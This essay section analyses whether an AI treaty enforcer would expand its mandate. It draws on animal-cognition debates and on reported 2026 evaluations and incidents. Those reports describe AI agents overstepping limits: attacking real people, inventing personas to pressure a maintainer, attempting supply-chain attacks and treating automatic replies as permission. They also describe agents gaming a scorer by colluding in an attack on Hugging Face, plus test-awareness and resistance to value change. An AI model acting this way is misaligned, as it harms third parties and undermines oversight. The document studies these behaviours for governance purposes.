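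*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models how an agent's behaviour changes with its incentives, and explicitly does not claim that the agent wants to keep its position or feels loyalty. Its evidence is a simulation and an experiment with two language models on 60 tasks, without real payments. The simulation can show that the theory is consistent, but not that it is true of AI agents in use. The model also has only one principal, whereas the weapons-ban enforcer would have a hundred.

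### Who owes the argument

Carlier and Davidson wrote that Hanson saw the literature as strong evidence against very high rents. Hanson denied saying this. He claimed that the burden of argument should fall on those who say that AI is "radically different" from the cases economists have studied.

Such a rule makes sense because every new case differs from the old ones in some way, and people who dislike a forecast can always point to a difference. Hanson had made a similar complaint about people who exempt AI from the long-run pattern of economic growth. A difference matters only if the old result depended on whatever has changed. Someone who claims an exception should therefore name a condition, show that the earlier result depended on it, and give evidence that it would be missing in the new case. Armstrong did the first two for enforcement, but left open whether institutions could control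 powerful AI.

Anyone who relies on history must also show that the record covers cases with the relevant features. A literature that includes hardly any agents more capable than their principals cannot create a presumption about such agents, however many papers it contains. Likewise, a critic who predicts mission creep from the history of human agencies should explain why that history applies to a body without human staff. A designer who replies that the enforcer has no ambition should show that ambition drove the growth of those agencies and that no other cause would have the same effect in the enforcer. Because of the extrapolator's circle, we cannot require either of them to observe AI enforcers at work first.

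A state considering the treaty needs to estimate the probability that the AI enforcer would ruin it, and one side's failure to prove its case doesn't provide that estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent ruins its principal in 1% of cases where institutions can punish it and 30% of cases where they can't. If there is a 10% chance that nobody could punish the AI enforcer, the overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. That is almost four times the 1% that the ordinary record would suggest, even though the critic has not come close to proving that AI is an exception.

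When one part of history doesn't apply, we can also look for a part that fits better. Hanson advised Carlier and Davidson to compare strange future scenarios with similarly strange ones from the past, and they suggested the history of military security, in which guards have sometimes killed the leaders they protected. Like an AI enforcer, a palace guard carries weapons on behalf of a principal it may be able to overpower. Historians could study how often guards turned on their rulers, and whether they did so less often when rulers divided the job among rival units.

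## Treating an AI institution as too human or not human enough

Palace guards have turned on rulers out of greed, fear and resentment. Using the guards' history to predict what an AI enforcer would do requires deciding whether an AI system could have anything like those motives, and it is easy to wrongly assume them or wrongly rule them out. Researchers who study animals have long argued over the same problem and have names for both mistakes.

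### Two errors from the study of animals

Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits to a system without sufficient evidence. De Waal (1997), in *Are we in anthropodenial?*, gives the example of rhesus monkeys, which bare their teeth in a grin when something intimidates them. Primatologists learned this from many hours of watching, but someone who doesn't know the species may think a grinning monkey is delighted.

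De Waal called the opposite mistake anthropodenial. In 1996 a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo, near Chicago, picked up a three-year-old boy who had fallen into her enclosure and carried him to a doorway. Some scientists suggested that her maternal instinct was confused, because people had raised her and taught her parental skills with a stuffed animal. De Waal pointed out that nobody would raise such doubts about a person who rescued an injured dog.

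Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, use the word "anthropectomy" (from the Greek for "human" and "cut out") to mean denying human-like traits to a system without sufficient evidence. "Anthropodenial" is slightly broader, because it also covers people who refuse to see animal traits in themselves.

De Waal accepts comparisons between animals and people as a source of ideas to test. If a chimpanzee seems to give false alarms to distract others from stolen food, researchers can work out what evidence would show that it was deceiving the other chimpanzees. A critic who suspects that an AI enforcer would be ambitious can likewise say what an ambitious enforcer would do that an unambitious one would not.

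He trusts such comparisons mainly because apes and humans are close relatives, so when they act alike, similar mental processes probably explain it. An AI system and an official who both ask for more money have no common ancestor, so this argument doesn't apply to AI.

### Why neither error is the safe default

Denying that an AI enforcer has human traits can look cautious. Psychologists usually begin with a null hypothesis, a claim they keep until the data count strongly enough against it. If the null hypothesis is that the enforcer has no ambition, concluding that it has ambition when it doesn't is a Type I error, and failing to conclude this when it does is a Type II error. Psychology students learn early that Type I errors are worse, which seems to favour denying the trait.

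Andrews and Huss reply in *Assumptions in animal cognition research* that failing to reject a claim is different from accepting it. Suppose an AI system turns out to be ambitious. An engineer who said "the system has no ambition" made a false claim, which is no better than falsely attributing ambition to a system that lacks it. An engineer who said "our tests found no ambition" was cautious and said nothing false, but reported only ignorance, which should not reassure the council much.

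Statistics also doesn't determine which claim should be the null hypothesis. One textbook recommends choosing the dull or disappointing outcome, but Andrews and Huss note that people disagree about which outcome is dull. Some would be amazed if apes could read minds, others if our closest relatives shared none of our psychology. Bausman and Halina (2018) similarly argue in *Not Null Enough* that calling the simpler hypothesis a "null" doesn't justify accepting it until someone refutes it.

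Dewey argues in *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy as Friendly Competitors* that no individual researcher can justify a general preference for explanations that stress similarity to humans or for those that stress difference, but that the field benefits when both kinds compete. Forecasts about AI enforcers could compete in the same way, with one team starting from the history of agencies, another from the behaviour of software, and both writing down their predictions before a trial.

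A state that has to vote on the treaty may still prepare more carefully for one error than for the other. If a safeguard reliably prevents mandate growth, adopting it means a loss of 1 unit, and growth would mean a loss of 50, the safeguard is worth adopting whenever the chance of growth is above 2%. This calculation can justify the safeguard without being evidence that the enforcer is ambitious.

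### Measuring AI against an idealised human

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, describes a bias he calls anthropofabulation, judging a nonhuman against an inflated idea of what humans can do. Critics say that neural networks are black boxes and exploit flaws in their rewards without learning the intended task. Buckner replies that human decisions are also opaque and that people notoriously exploit rewards too.

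The same bias could distort how we judge the weapons-ban enforcer. An AI that stretched its rules in one inspection out of fifty would look dangerous compared with an imaginary inspector who never did. If real inspectors stretched theirs in one inspection out of twenty, the AI would be an improvement, at least on that measure.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) identify two ways of underrating language models. The first is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

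This matters for tests of safety as well as skill. If an enforcer never asks for extra tasks during a trial, it may have no tendency to ask, or the trial may have given it no way to.

The second mistake is to dismiss an ability because the model exercises it differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a network that can add, using a general method it has learned that is unlike ours. Likewise, if an enforcer steadily took on new tasks through a process unlike ambition, the council would have much the same problem as with an ambitious official, though it might need a different remedy. Millière and Rathkopf recommend using human abilities as a first guide to what to look for in a machine, and revising that guide as researchers learn how the machine works.

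### The enforcer's budget and its ego

Anyone who says an AI enforcer "will want a bigger budget" is assuming that something in the AI has the same effect as an official's wish for pay or rank. Without evidence of that, the claim is anthropomorphic, though it may still correctly predict what the enforcer does.

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained AI agents in a game with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. They then moved the agents to levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agents still collected all the keys, although they could use only half of them. A habit learned when keys were scarce explains this just as well as greed, the motive an observer might see in it. An enforcer that had always been short of computing power in training might request as much as it could get for a similar reason.

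Saying "It has no ego, so it cannot expand" is the opposite mistake, because ego was not the only reason institutions expanded. Causes in an institution's structure and surroundings would remain, and the machine might overreach even without an ego. Pierucci and colleagues mention agents that learned to cut down trees in a simple simulated world. While the agents were still clumsy, cutting faster always brought more reward. Once they became competent, they felled every tree and went long periods without reward before they found a sustainable rate. If an enforcer's early training always rewarded it for shutting down more equipment, it too might keep going after that stopped being useful.

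Both examples involve small agents in simple games, so they show only that overreach without ego is possible.

### An institution is not one person

Even a body whose members are all human may have no consistent wishes, though people say that an agency "wanted" more power, as if it were one person. Suppose the treaty's council has three equal blocs and votes by majority on three options: keep the mandate as it is, extend it to chemical weapons, or extend it to cyberweapons.

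| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep | Chemical | Cyber |
| B | Chemical | Cyber | Keep |
| C | Cyber | Keep | Chemical |

Two of the council's three blocs would rather keep the mandate as it is than add chemical weapons. Two would rather add chemical weapons than cyberweapons, and two would rather add cyberweapons than keep the mandate as it is. Each option loses to another, so the council as a whole has no first choice. If it votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the result depends on which pair comes first. One would need to know who sets the agenda to predict whether the mandate will grow.

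The word "enforcer" might likewise refer to thousands of copies of a model with different instructions, together with the software that connects them and the people who run it. If the enforcer requests more computing power every January, the cause might be something about the model, or it might be a yearly form on which the operators ask what further resources it needs. If the form is the cause, the council can stop the requests by deleting that question.

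### Human patterns from human text

Language models do have one connection with people that might replace kinship in de Waal's argument. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including ministers' memoirs, budget requests and novels about scheming officials. A model that can predict how an agency head would finish a memo can also write the memo. If the operators told an enforcer that it was the director of an inspectorate, it might act like the directors in that writing.

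Several experiments suggest that models can acquire a general pattern of conduct, or persona, from text. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the new model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The code was just as flawed in those examples, so the difference seems to have come from the kind of assistant they implied.

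OpenAI researchers followed this up in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity inside the model that they linked to a "toxic persona", and they could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening that pattern. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

Writing about AI can also affect how AI models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with different amounts of discussion of AI behaving well or badly. Extra synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about misbehaving AI raised them. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. The models were small by current standards, and their test scores may not predict how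 an AI would behave over months of work in real laboratories.

None of these experiments varied how much writing about officials and power was in the models' training data. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, only one of them on writing about officials who enlarged their departments, and compare how often each generated requests for new tasks when it had the chance. The result is hard to guess. Human writing also describes inspectors who refused improper orders and judges who struck down official overreach, so a model could learn the restraints on mandate growth as well as the causes.

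Pierucci and colleagues also cite research in which researchers asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently and were more opposed to having their values changed. This opposition resembles the bias towards keeping one's desires that Gallow derived, and it could likewise slow authorised growth. But the models were only answering questions, and they might act differently in office.

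### Do groups of AI agents behave like organisations?

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) calls a group of AI agents a "partial organizational analogue". Like a human organisation, such a group divides work, passes results between members and follows routines. According to Liu, however, it depends on prompts, shared memory, tools and permissions instead of the motivation, trust and professional identity that a human organisation depends on. A "reviewer" agent, for example, belongs to no profession and reviews because its instructions and permissions lead it to.

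Liu simulated each of 8,000 tasks under seven ways of organising agents. The table compares six of these with the seventh, a single agent working alone. Efficiency and quality are in points, and the last column is in percentage points.

| Form | Efficiency | Quality | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: agents work in sequence | −4.28 | −6.17 | −5.3 |
| Hierarchy: a manager divides and combines the work | −7.92 | −11.49 | −11.6 |
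| Committee: agents debate in ordinary language | −12.69 | −42.10 | −24.0 |
| Market: agents take on work through structured contracts | +0.03 | +3.33 | +5.8 |
| Blackboard: agents share a common memory | +7.60 | +11.74 | +19.5 |
| Adaptive: the form changes to suit the task | +11.43 | +14.00 | +23.2 |

Liu attributes the poor results of the first three forms to handoffs. Each time one agent passes work to another, some information may get lost and somebody has to check the result. Liu measures efficiency as

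quality × chance of success / (1 + λ × cost)

where λ sets how heavily cost counts. The cost includes the cost of handoffs, so a form with many handoffs scores worse partly by definition. Quality and success fell as well, but in a simulation those also depend on rules that the researcher wrote.

In Liu's headline comparison, institutional forms designed for AI were 395% more efficient than forms that imitate human ones. Liu's figures give 395% only if we leave the market out of the human group, although markets are as much a human institution as committees are. With the market included, the advantage falls to about 240%.

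A simulation like this can show what follows from its assumptions, for example that copying a human organisation chart will do more harm than good if handoffs lose enough information. It cannot measure how much information real agents lose, and running thousands of simulated tasks makes the estimates very precise without making the assumptions more accurate.

Liu also tested the forms with real language models, and the ranking changed. With commercial models, the single agent was the most efficient, scoring 81 against 54 for the adaptive form, 45 for the blackboard and 40 for the pipeline. With weaker open-source models, the pipeline produced the best quality, 76 against 69 for the single agent, although it had lowered quality in the simulation. Liu ran each form only 12 times with the commercial models and eight times with the others, so these results can't settle the ranking either.

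One result is relevant to preventing mandate growth, although mandate growth was not among the outcomes. When agents debated in ordinary language, adding more of them never improved efficiency, but structured communication could make larger groups worthwhile if the agents' errors were independent enough. If a council asked five copies of the enforcer to vote on whether a new search was within the enforcer's mandate, all five might make the same mistake.

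Liu also states that AI agents do not defend their status or form informal coalitions. This is a premise of the study, so the study can't be evidence for it. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which language-model agents in simulated markets divided the goods between them or competed less, without being told to. This behavior looks rather like an informal coalition, whatever caused it.

### A temporary exception that becomes permanent

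Some software projects give AI agents job titles such as product manager, developer and tester. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, call the result a "phantom bureaucracy". A human developer who remembers earlier decisions may object to a bad specification, but an agent without that memory may implement it, and the testing agent may then confirm that the software works as specified. Wang and colleagues accept that job titles help people supervise the agents, but think the titles are a poor guide to how the agents should work together.

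One of their invented examples suggests how a mandate could grow without anyone wanting it to. An agent adds a temporary fix so that two programs can exchange data. Months later, another agent finds the fix with no record of its purpose, mistakes it for a permanent requirement and builds on it.

Suppose the treaty's council lets the enforcer read the messages of one laboratory's staff for a week during an emergency. If the enforcer's memory stores the permission without the end date, later copies may treat it as standing policy and apply it to other laboratories. Human institutions also expand through precedent, but the remedy could be simpler for an AI. Storing a reason and an expiry date with every permission would prevent this kind of expansion, though it would do little to stop a human official looking for an excuse.

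### Institutional rules without a conscience

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci and colleagues are more optimistic about borrowing from human institutions, provided that designers borrow the rules without the feelings. They draw on Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, who distinguished norms from rules. "The enforcer must not read private messages during an inspection" is a norm. Adding "or else the council will suspend its access for a month" turns it into a rule.

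People often follow norms because of moral commitments, emotions or concern for their reputation. Pierucci and colleagues think AI systems may have no reliable equivalent, so their model relies entirely on formal sanctions. An agent's payoff from an action is u − S, where u is the payoff before any sanction and S is the sanction. If breaking a rule brings an extra 10 and the sanction is 15, the agent loses 5 by breaking it.

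That result requires the council to catch every violation. If it catches only half, the average sanction is 7.5, and breaking the rule brings an average gain of 2.5.

The model also keeps one assumption about motives, that the agent weighs penalties against gains. One of the language models in Malenfant's experiment mostly ignored its own losses, so a sanction might not deter an agent like that.

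Suspension has a second effect that doesn't depend on the enforcer's motives, because an enforcer that has lost its access to private messages can't read them. This effect carries over to machines more safely than deterrence does, as long as the council really controls the access.

### Restating a claim without motives

We can test a claimed likeness between an AI system and a person by restating the claim without words for human motives and checking whether the prediction still follows. De Waal jokes that calling genes selfish is like calling a snowball greedy because it grows as it rolls downhill. Without the word "greedy", we can still predict that the snowball will grow, because snow sticks to it. But we can't predict that it will turn toward deeper snow, because it would do that only if it actually wanted more.

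Here is the same test for some claims about the weapons-ban enforcer:

| Claim | Restatement | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| It will want a bigger budget | Training rewarded it for finding illegal pathogens, and extra computing power helped it find more | It may request computing power, mainly where this improves detection |
| It will be afraid of closure | In training, it scored worse whenever someone switched it off before it had finished | It may resist or avoid being switched off in the middle of a task, but the prediction about its twentieth year is much weaker |
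| It will resent rival agencies | None is obvious | Nothing, until someone proposes a cause |
| It will be loyal to the council | Training rewarded it for following the council's instructions | It will probably follow instructions like those in its training, but unfamiliar ones are less certain |
| It has no ego, so it cannot expand | Nothing in the system or around it can add to its tasks | Nothing, because the council can add tasks |

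The restatements describe possible training histories, which the developers could check against their records. The last two rows cover reassuring claims, which need the test as much as alarming ones do. Claims about the governments on the council don't need it, because governments are run by people, who have motives.

Experts could use the test too. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms were common, and increasingly so, in work on language models. They consider the tendency automatic and unconscious even in people with advanced technical knowledge. Wang and colleagues warn against anthropomorphism in their title but describe AI agents as "amnesic". That word passes the test, because the same failures follow if we say instead that information outside an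 agent's input and stored records doesn't affect what it does.

A claim that passes this test may still be false, because the restated cause may not exist, and one that fails may be true, since an AI system could have something that works like resentment even if nobody can yet describe it in other terms. Banning every human word would go too far. Andrews and Huss observe that scientists who object to human language about animals still write about animals' memories, goals and fears. Andrews and Huss advise researchers to define a property carefully before looking for it in another species. "Ambition" would be acceptable in a forecast about the enforcer if it meant, for example, that the system proposes wider tasks without being asked, and does so more often when the council is likely to agree.

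## What tests and incidents show about AI agents and their limits

If ambition in an AI system means proposing wider tasks unprompted, researchers could look for it in existing systems. But the best-documented tests of 2026 measured only whether an AI agent, a language model that works through many steps using software tools, broke the rules when given a task it could hardly finish within them.

### Overreach and growth

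Suppose the weapons-ban enforcer is investigating a laboratory and searches the director's home, which the treaty forbids. If it then goes back to ordinary inspections, it has overreached within one task. But if it starts searching directors' homes routinely, its activities have grown beyond its mandate, which is mission creep. The first search looks the same in both cases, so we can only tell them apart by what happens afterwards.

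If an enforcer's role were growing, its breaches would become more frequent or more varied. An enforcer that broke a rule in one inspection out of fifty, year after year, would be defective, but its role would not be growing.

A single breach leads to lasting growth only if something makes the behaviour continue. Later copies of the enforcer might read about the search and treat it as normal practice. Developers might reward the system in training because the search found a pathogen, which would make the next version more likely to do the same. Or the council might notice that home searches work and authorise them, which is the only one of these routes that would widen the formal mandate.

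### Pursuit of an assigned goal

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. They had open internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

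Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, overstepping in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are rough guides at best, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and some later agents built on what an earlier one had left behind.

AISI concluded that the agents did this to complete the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. This evidence supports an explanation that doesn't require the agent to have a career or an ego. As instrumental convergence would suggest, accounts and access to other people's software can help an agent finish a job even if it has no use for them afterwards.

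In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the incident in a simulation to find out what would have stopped Mythos 5. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When it resumed the task, however, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section with an instruction not to attack, and it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

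A plain prohibition was therefore much more effective than evidence of harm, though it did not always work. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". They listed clearly invalid arguments that Mythos 5 gave about the maintainer, and every one supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They think the bias was probably towards completing the assigned task, but say this is hard to establish.

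The gap between an AI agent's answers and its actions matters for oversight. If a council asked its enforcer whether it would ever search a private home, the enforcer might give the correct answer but act differently in the middle of a difficult investigation. Its answers could still be useful if a separate copy of the system reviewed each planned search. With accurate information and no task of its own to finish, that copy might object to searches the first copy was about to make.

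### Unclear limits

In its account of the incident, OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents in AISI's exercise how they could and could not use the internet. AISI says it had not been clear that such instructions were necessary for models whose training was supposed to make them behave well.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of clearer limits. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target uses. The researchers wrote 100 simulated scenarios and ran each five times. In each scenario, a model faced a difficult cybersecurity challenge, with a list of the networks it was allowed to attack and usually a summary of earlier failed attempts. The list did not include outside software projects.

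Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older GPT-5.5 never tried to, although Souly and colleagues tested it on fewer scenarios.

They then took the ten scenarios that had provoked the most overreach from GPT-6 Astra in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 52% of runs (26 of 50) to 8% (4 of 49). Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that unclear limits were a cause in those scenarios, though the remaining 8% needs another explanation.

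The weapons-ban treaty could include a similar sentence forbidding every power it does not grant. The sentence might help less in the treaty, because the treaty would have to define what counts as making a pathogen, and that definition would leave more to interpret than a list of network addresses does.

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra also asked the operator to approve a specific action in 82% of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Nobody was there to answer, so GPT-6 Astra received a standard automatic message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this message as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic.

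This result may be the most relevant to a human council, because a busy secretariat that answered every message from its enforcer with "noted, please continue" could grant new powers without meaning to. The simulations ended too early to show whether an agent would keep using a permission gained this way.

### Pressure from other agents

An incident in the same month involved many more agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a program. The agents were supposed to work alone and had no authority to contact each other or attack an outside company. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

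OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the weakness they had to use could not do what the task required. They were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

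Pursuit of an assigned goal can explain why such an agent would start to cheat, but it does not fully explain what the group did. Some agents ran experiments that risked their own scores to gain information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and gave out hundreds of jobs. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it. Unclear limits do not fully explain the behaviour either, since METR describes agents that joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task.

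The message exchange thus gave agents information, jobs and a common project that they would not have had alone. It is uncertain how much difference this made, because METR's analysis covers only agents that used the exchange at some point. Measuring the difference would require comparing them with agents that had the same impossible tasks but never found the exchange. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, also quotes a passage about an agent that declined to take part after judging the activity malicious.

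METR warns that the records were so long that it had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI tools, and that OpenAI could redact non-public information. Even so, the incident is hard to reconcile with Liu's premise that AI agents do not form informal coalitions.

The group also had some features of a lasting institution. The coordinator had taken over the role from an earlier agent, which had set up the main message exchange. The agents developed shared rules for claiming jobs and stopping each other's work. But the episode lasted less than a week, and activity dropped sharply as OpenAI's runs ended.

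In a smaller example of continuity, one agent in AISI's exercise left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. One agent's breach therefore made later breaches easier, which is one of the links between overreach and growth. The goal stayed the same throughout, so the later agents were continuing an unauthorised method rather than taking up a new task.

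### Imitation of people

The evidence that agents overreach because they imitate people is much weaker. The agents in the Hugging Face incident appointed a successor and used words such as "owner" and "veto", as people in an office might. They could have learned this from human writing, but dividing up work and making someone responsible for each part would help almost any group with a common aim, so the resemblance does not show where the behaviour came from.

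Records of what agents did cannot settle this, because the relevant difference lies in the agents' training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that a full investigation should ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues say their evidence about training is indirect because they lacked the developers' information.

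### Why the rates differ so much

In November, Järviniemi and colleagues reported results for eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. They also examined the models' written reasoning to see why the models stopped short of an attack.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
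| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but the reasons for those scores suggest different forecasts. If practical obstacles held GPT-5.5 back, a similar model with better tools or more skill might overreach. An enforcer would have much better access to laboratories than these agents had to other people's software, so a council should want to know why its system stayed within bounds as well as how often.

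Most of Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, which may mean that their training had improved. But they were also much more likely to recognise that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the improvement would remain in a situation that did not look like a test.

Awareness of a simulation can also affect results in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, and a model may be more likely to attack targets it judges to be imaginary. Souly and colleagues still count the attacks as violations, because the instructions put those targets out of scope whether or not they were real. They also found that the model sometimes attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real.

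In AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra overreached more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but an OpenAI evaluation ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI built it after the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its assigned scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results of 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards and 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Socket, a security company, criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings in its article *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI's technical account of the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), does acknowledge that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

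Both results can be correct, since a model may have learned to avoid one kind of overreach without learning to respect limits in general. If so, no single percentage describes how likely a model is to exceed its instructions, and a forecaster could not simply apply the 0% or 29% figure to an enforcer.

The tests were also far from normal use. AISI switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, and Souly and colleagues wrote their scenarios to bring out the behaviour they were studying. Every task was a hacking challenge, which involves looking for unexpected ways in. Nobody had built these models to enforce rules on others. The results show that an AI can overreach without ambition, but not how often AI enforcers would do so.

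Two other incidents in 2026 add little evidence about causes. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during evaluations, after a configuration error left a test environment connected to the internet. Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics and accessed non-public files.

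A newer AISI test measured ability. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The network was their assigned target, so they were following instructions, and the result doesn't show a lack of restraint. It still matters for models that practical obstacles had held back, because a more capable successor would meet fewer of those obstacles.

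Developers can act as a counteracting cause. *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, reports that OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because its safeguards might not be enough to prevent supply chain attacks. The article devotes one sentence to the decision and gives no test results, so it is weak evidence about the model. If the article is right about the reason, the company suspended a planned launch rather than rely on the model to refrain from attacks. A treaty council could likewise reserve the power to hold back a new version of its enforcer.

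### Testing for growth itself

None of these tests measured mandate growth. They followed agents through a single task or a few days of work, and none gave a model a position with a continuing budget, discretion over cases or a jurisdiction it could try to widen. AI agents have held more limited roles in scientific publishing, as authors and reviewers. This shows that they can fill such roles, but not whether they would try to expand them.

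*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes studying such questions by experiment. Human institutions are hard to compare because their rules, members, resources and histories all differ. Researchers could instead create populations of AI agents with the same models, tasks and resources, and give each population different rules. If the populations behaved differently over repeated trials, the rules would be the likely cause.

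Törnberg's main example is science conducted by AI agents. One population of agents might have to review other agents' papers before publishing its own, while another reviewed voluntarily. Researchers would measure what each population achieved separately from whether it kept to the purposes and limits people set, because an institution could become more productive while going beyond its mandate. He has also set up MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents with written rules that software can read and a public log of every decision. He has not yet reported results from this research programme, and he warns that principles drawn from human institutions may not work for AI agents at all.

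The same design could test an enforcer. Researchers could simulate a treaty with a few hundred laboratories and give each population of agents the same inspections, in three stages:

1. The agents carry out ordinary inspections that they can complete within the rules.
2. The researchers introduce cases that the agents cannot settle without breaking a rule.
3. The researchers remove those cases, replace every agent with a fresh copy and return to ordinary inspections.

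Breaches that occur only in the second stage would be overreach. If the breaches continued in the third stage, after the difficulty had gone and new agents had taken over, the population's activities would have grown.

Each experiment would then change one suspected cause and keep everything else the same:

| Suspected cause | What the researchers would change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
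| Pursuit of an assigned goal | Score agents on pathogens found, or on inspections properly completed | More breaches when the score counts pathogens |
| Unclear limits | Leave unlisted powers unmentioned, or forbid them | Fewer breaches when the rules forbid them |
| Precedent | Let fresh copies read about earlier exceptions, or delete those records | Breaches continue in the third stage only with the records |
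| Pressure from other agents | Let inspectors exchange messages, or keep them apart | Breaches spread from one laboratory to others |
| Imitation of people | Call the agent the director of an inspectorate, or an inspection program | More requests for new tasks under the human title |

The comparison in the last row would only partly test imitation, because both versions would have been trained on the same human writing. But it would be much cheaper than training two models from scratch.

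Such a study would need many populations. Suppose breaches persist in 40% of populations with the old records and 20% of those without. With ten populations in each group, the expected result is persistent breaches in four populations with the records and two without, and chance alone would often produce a gap that large. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is √(0.4 × 0.6/10 + 0.2 × 0.8/10) = 0.2, as large as the difference. With a hundred populations in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.06, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference.

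Causes may also work only in combination. For example, records of earlier exceptions might matter little unless the limits are unclear. Törnberg suggests factorial designs, which test every combination of settings. The five causes in the table, with two settings each, give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

Principals giving new tasks to a capable body is the cause with the strongest support from human history, and it is also the hardest to test this way. If language models played the hundred governments, the experiment would show how language models behave in that role rather than how governments behave. Diplomats could take the council's seats instead, as in a war game, but they would know that no real laboratory was at stake.

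An experiment on a hundred copies of one model also tests only that model. Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, behaved very differently in the same scenarios, so a council that relied on such an experiment would have to repeat it for each new version of its enforcer.
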